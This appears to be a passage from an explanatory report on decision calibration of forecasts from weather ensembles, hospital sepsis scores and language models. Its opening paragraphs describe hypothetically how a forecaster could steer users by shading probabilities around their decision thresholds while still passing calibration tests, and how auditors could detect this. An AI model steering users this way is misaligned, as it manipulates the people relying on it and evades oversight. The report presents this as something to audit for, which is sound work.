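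Unlike an honest forecaster, one that steers also has to take account of the user's threshold. If the judge raised hers to 0.6, the steering forecaster would report 0.6 for the 30 guilty defendants and only 20 innocent ones. An auditor can test for this by submitting the same cases twice with different stated thresholds and checking whether the forecasts change. With a language model, the auditor should also repeat the question at the same threshold, because the answers may vary even when the threshold doesn't. Many forecasts just above the threshold are another warning sign. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a forecaster steers as effectively as possible, a user who is left uncertain is only just persuaded, while a user who takes the action the forecaster likes least is certain it is right.

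None of the papers on steering described here tests a deployed model, so they provide no evidence that any model in use adjusts its probabilities to influence people. They show that a forecaster could steer users and still pass the test if its developer rewarded it for users' actions. Varying the stated threshold would be an easy way to look for such behavior, because it requires no data on outcomes.

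Users can also keep their thresholds secret. If the forecaster knows only that the judge's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a forecast of p leads to conviction with probability p. The expected conviction rate is then the average forecast, which calibration fixes at 30 percent, so the forecaster gains nothing by withholding what it knows. This won't work for a hospital that has to program its alert threshold into the vendor's software.

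## Three deployed settings: weather, hospitals and language models

When a hospital programs its alert threshold into a vendor's software, the vendor learns how it could steer the hospital's doctors, but an auditor also learns how to group the cases. In other deployments, forecasters and auditors learn much less about the user. The table compares three kinds of forecast that people already rely on, using the same five questions for each.

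| Question | Weather service | Hospital sepsis score | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the decision known? | Not for the public, sometimes for a business customer | Partly, because the hospital sets the alert threshold | Rarely |
| Is the user's response known? | Rarely | Largely, from treatment orders | Rarely |
| Are outcomes recorded? | Yes | Yes, but treatment affects the record | Rarely |
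| Does the action change the outcome? | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Does the forecaster gain from a particular action? | Usually little | Possibly, depending on the contract | Possibly, depending on how the developer makes money |

### Weather

Of the three settings, weather forecasting comes closest to the conditions that the guarantees assume. Stations and satellites record the weather whether or not anyone acted on the forecast. Covering a crop changes the damage but not the temperature, so an auditor should check forecasts of frost rather than crop losses. A public weather service earns nothing when a farmer covers a crop, although it may prefer a false alarm to a missed storm.

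Weather services get their probabilities from ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict heavy rain, the probability is 30 percent. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025. The second version, dated 12 May 2026 in ECMWF's model card *AIFS ENS v2*, produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead. The US agency NOAA launched its own AI ensemble in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The agency also runs a hybrid of 31 AI forecasts and 31 physics-based ones, which NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes as consistently better than either kind alone.

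*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF trained the first version on a proper score, the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the Brier scores for every possible cutoff, such as rain above 1 mm, above 2 mm and so on. It therefore averages over cutoffs as well as users' thresholds, and gives no special weight to the combination of cutoff and threshold that matters to a particular farmer.

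Published checks of the model's calibration have produced conflicting results. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AI model's errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the AI model tends to forecast tropical cyclones that are too weak. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the AI ensemble is better on most reliability scores and that its forecasts are slightly too spread out.

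Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found the opposite problem when they compared wind forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations in late 2025. The AI and physics-based ensembles were both strongly overconfident, with forecasts too close together, and the AI ensemble was worse. Both did worse than a simple forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. Correcting the ensembles with 60 days of past data removed most of the difference between them and made both better than the simple forecast up to 11 days ahead.

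Rain forecasts have a similar problem. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of the forecasts with their typical error, using satellite observations. The ratio of spread to error should be 1, but one day ahead it was 0.50 for the first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble and 0.66 for the physics-based one. Retraining the AI model on satellite data raised its ratio to 0.83. Part of the disagreement with ECMWF may come from the choice of observations, since a forecast for a grid square 30 km wide can be right on average and still miss the wind at one station. Users should look for a calibration check on the quantity and place that matter to them.

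### The cost-loss method

Meteorologists have long judged forecasts with a decision task much like the doctor's. Protection costs C, and an unprotected user loses L if the event happens. Protecting is the best response when the probability exceeds C/L, which meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio.

ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* compares three months of rain forecasts from the physics-based ensemble with what happened. The forecasts gave the probability, six days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours. When the forecast was 20 percent, that much rain fell 20 percent of the time, but when the forecast was 90 percent, it fell only 60 percent of the time.

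Suppose a builder can cover a site for 75 and would lose 100 if rain fell on it uncovered. Covering the site is worthwhile when the probability of rain is above a threshold of 0.75, so the builder covers it at a forecast of 90 percent. But it rains on only 60 percent of those days, so leaving the site uncovered would cost 60 on average, and trusting the forecast wastes an average of 15. A second builder, who can cover the site for 50, is right to cover it but saves an average of 10, not the 40 that the forecast implied. A third, whose threshold is 0.15, can take the forecasts of 20 percent at face value.

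To find the first builder's bias, an auditor needs every forecast above 75 percent, weighted by how often the model gave it. ECMWF's reliability diagrams show how often the event occurred at each forecast probability and how often each probability was given, so users can calculate the bias for each of their own actions from the published charts. The guide also advises users to correct the probabilities themselves, even when the errors are small.

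Researchers usually summarize cost-loss results as relative economic value:

value = (E_average − E_forecast) / (E_average − E_perfect).

Each E is the user's average expense when relying on the long-run frequency, the forecast or a perfect forecast. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble's one-day-ahead forecasts had positive value for cost-loss ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. A single forecast had positive value only between about 0.06 and 0.56, because it gives cautious and bold users the same answer.

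However, this measure can hide poor calibration. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. This would credit the first builder with whichever threshold worked best in hindsight, so a forecast that is always too high could still get a perfect score. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) instead uses the cost-loss ratio itself as the threshold, which tests the probabilities as stated. A weather service could publish both values, and the difference between them would show how much each user could gain by moving the threshold.

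### Decision calibration of weather forecasts

Raeth and Ludwig (2025) describe *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* as the first study to apply decision calibration to current weather models. They compared an AI research model, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on data from 2021. They could not find existing cost functions for weather decisions, so they made up plausible ones for protecting plants from frost, protecting people from heat and selling wind power in advance.

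The two models had about equally good standard scores for forecasting temperature. But 15 days ahead, the AI model's gap between predicted and actual cost was up to 19 percent smaller than the other model's for hardy plants and up to 15 percent larger for plants that mild cold damages. Its actual costs ranged from 15 percent lower than the other model's to 11 percent higher. The models differed little on wind power, where the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

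These figures don't isolate decision calibration, because Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap between predicted and actual cost for each forecast separately and then averaged the sizes of the gaps. Suppose either mistake costs 5 and the chance of frost is 50 percent. A correct forecast predicts a cost of 2.5 every night, but the actual cost is always 0 or 5, so the average gap is 2.5 even though predicted and actual costs match on average. The measure therefore penalizes uncertainty as well as bias. Raeth and Ludwig also compared each model with its own reference data. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, cold and wind, warns that model rankings for temperature can reverse when the reference changes.

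A search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 returned no other weather study of this kind. Such studies would require a weather service to archive its forecasts as issued and businesses to share their costs. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that many businesses keep these costs private for commercial reasons.

### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

A service that issues public forecasts may have no way to learn its users' costs. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly probabilities of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the right response depends on each farmer's land, irrigation, seeds and other income, which the forecaster can't see. The forecasts therefore gave calibrated probabilities instead of advice on when to plant.

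The researchers also had to consider what farmers could see for themselves. In one region, past arrival dates alone gave a 9 percent chance that the monsoon would arrive in the week after 26 June. But farmers know if the monsoon hasn't arrived by that date, and in years when it hasn't, the chance is 42 percent. One AI model's raw probabilities were overconfident, so they blended two AI models with a statistical model that accounts for the dry weeks so far. The blended forecasts were well calibrated on past years.

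Aitken and colleagues suggest judging a forecast's value by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by one season's harvest, which depends too much on luck. A change in decisions can show that farmers found the forecast relevant, provided they understood it. But an overconfident forecast can also change decisions, so the forecasting service still has to compare its probabilities with how often it rained.

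### Hospitals

A hospital knows more about its users than a weather service does, but its outcomes are harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with alerts switched on. At each health system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The next table gives their results, with net benefit calculated from their figures.

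| Health system | Alert threshold | Sepsis if flagged | Sepsis if not flagged | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 2% | 6 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1% | 14 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 1% | 6 |

Medical researchers routinely report the figures in the third and fourth columns as positive and negative predictive values. These are also the frequencies for each recommended action, so a decision calibration audit would need only the average forecast in each group as well. Every flagged patient at Emory had a score of at least 37, and 25 percent of them had sepsis. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would overestimate their risk by at least 12 percentage points on average. The overestimate would be at least 15 points at MetroHealth and at least 1 point at Michigan.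 Epic's score is not meant as a probability, but a hospital could use its own records to convert it into one and then publish the average forecast for each group.

The results also depend on how the event is defined. At Emory, 25 percent of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about 4 percent of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. To decide whether to go to the bedside now, a doctor needs the second figure.

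Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, is the clinical practice closest to decision calibration. It calculates a model's net benefit for a doctor with a treatment threshold of t:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The last factor is how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good done by catching a case. For the doctor in earlier examples, with a threshold of 0.4, it is 4/6. A decision curve plots net benefit for every t and compares it with treating everyone and with treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero.

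The last column of the table assumes a threshold of 0.10, which might suit a doctor deciding whether to order a blood test. At Emory, the alerts catch about 21 cases per 1,000 patients and raise about 63 false alarms. Each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a case at this threshold, so the net benefit is 21 − 63/9 = 14. Testing everyone would have a negative net benefit at all four health systems. At each of them, fewer than 40 percent of flagged patients have sepsis, so the doctor with a threshold of 0.4 should not treat every flagged patient.

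If a model's curve never falls below the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody, no doctor who chooses between two actions has any external regret. This guarantee is weaker than decision calibration. The four-group model from earlier would pass this test for the doctor with a threshold of 0.25, although her losses were 100 higher than the forecasts implied. A hospital that draws decision curves needs only the average forecast on each side of the threshold to check decision calibration too.

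### What happens after staff see the score

These figures come from hospitals where staff could see the alerts, so treatment may have changed the outcomes. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis was about as common after the new model's introduction as before. All four health systems had used alerts from Epic's original model until then, so the similar rates don't show that alerts have no effect.

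Treatment can also make sepsis look more common. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which they identified from a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show a case of sepsis and the alert will look correct. An alert that leads to early treatment and prevents organ failure will look like a false alarm, so the two errors could cancel out.

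Wong and colleagues note a related problem in the original model. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already decided to treat.

Tuttle and colleagues avoided part of this problem because the model they tested didn't show its scores to staff. But they tested a general version of the model, while the four health systems in the table used versions adjusted to their own patients, so comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of the alerts. Neither study measured calibration at the same hospital before and after staff could see the scores, so they don't show how acting on the scores changed calibration.

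A hospital could find out by recording scores silently for a period before switching on the alerts. Once they are on, it would need to log each score, the threshold in force, whether anyone saw the alert, and what treatment followed. It would also need a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on the doctor's orders, at least for a sample of patients whose charts specialists review. The hospital still can't tell from these records what would have happened if the doctor had chosen the other action, unless it sometimes varies treatment at random or can defend a causal assumption.

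### Language models

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, by Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), tests how well current language models forecast real events. The researchers asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events that were still undecided on 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a certain figure. The models could search only pages published before that date.

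GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score, 0.173, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind at 0.181, but its ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for Astra. With 287 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Astra's result is so close to this that it is consistent with perfect calibration, but Opus's ECE is probably too high to be due to chance. On 54 questions that were also open on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market price.

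These averages don't show how reliable the forecasts are for a particular user's decision. Accuracy varied widely by subject, and forecasts about culture and weather were, on average, no better than answering 50 percent. Anyone with the individual forecasts could estimate the bias above and below a chosen threshold, but if the threshold split the questions evenly, the 95 percent interval for each estimate could be as wide as ±8 percentage points. For the subject with the fewest questions (13), the interval could be as wide as ±27 points even without a split.

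The findings for football forecasts are similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities of a win, draw or loss broadly matched the results, with errors in several probability ranges. However, these probabilities were averaged across seven models, which can cancel out the models' individual errors. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result they considered most likely was correct for 73 percent of forecasts in the highest confidence group and 50 percent in the lowest, so higher confidence went with greater accuracy, but the ratings weren't calibrated probabilities of being right.

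### Does training for calibration carry over?

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that training language models on correct answers improved calibration, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers left them highly overconfident. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not penalize overconfidence. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that also corrects the probabilities.

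There is little evidence on whether such improvements last when the task changes. Wang and colleagues included two models, JEV and StartLux-Decision, whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities. Both scored close to a constant forecast of 50 percent. But neither could search for evidence, and without search even the best of the other eight models had a Brier score of 0.202. The two models' scores may therefore reflect a lack of information rather than poor calibration.

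*Large Decision Models* (2026) found that training improved accuracy more reliably on familiar sets of answers than on new ones, which gives some reason to expect the same of calibration. The earlier results on emotion classification also support this expectation, since temperature scaling worked much better when researchers fitted it on the kind of text they were testing. Developers should therefore check calibration again for each new use.

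*StartLux-Decision* (2026) warns that calibrated predictions may not stay calibrated once other software selects among them. Suppose two models each answer 80 or 20 percent, both are calibrated, and they make independent errors about an event that happens half the time. A program that always takes the higher answer will report 80 percent in 66 of 100 cases, but the event will happen in only 48 of those 66, or 73 percent. The developer should therefore test the calibration of the final number used to make a decision, because testing each model alone would miss the error.

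Decision calibration is easiest to apply to language models in software whose actions and thresholds are written into the code, such as a program that sends support requests to different departments or checks another program's work before accepting it. The software can log every forecast, and staff can check a random sample of cases, including those the software let through.

### Why assistants are harder to audit

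Suppose someone asks an assistant how likely a landlord is to return a deposit. The user may be deciding whether to sue, whether to repaint a wall or how much to spend next month, and each decision has a different threshold. Repainting the wall may change whether the landlord returns the deposit, so the user needs a forecast for each action. The conversation usually ends before the outcome is known. The users who return to report it may mostly be those with a surprising or unhappy result, so their reports would be a poor sample.

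The developer's interests are also less clear than a weather service's. A company that earns money from subscriptions or purchases could benefit more from some answers than from others, although these studies don't show that any assistant adjusts its probabilities for this reason.

None of these language-model studies reports calibration separately for each action a user might take. An arXiv search in December 2026 for work on decision calibration of language models also found no such figures.

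An assistant could collect the missing information from users who agree to take part. It would ask what they are choosing between and how bad each mistake would be, and record the probability it gave for each option. On an agreed date, it would ask what they did and what happened. The developer would have to follow up with a random sample of those who didn't reply. For users who don't want to describe their decision, the assistant could still record the forecast and outcome and report the bias within each range of forecasts, as a weather service does for users it doesn't know.
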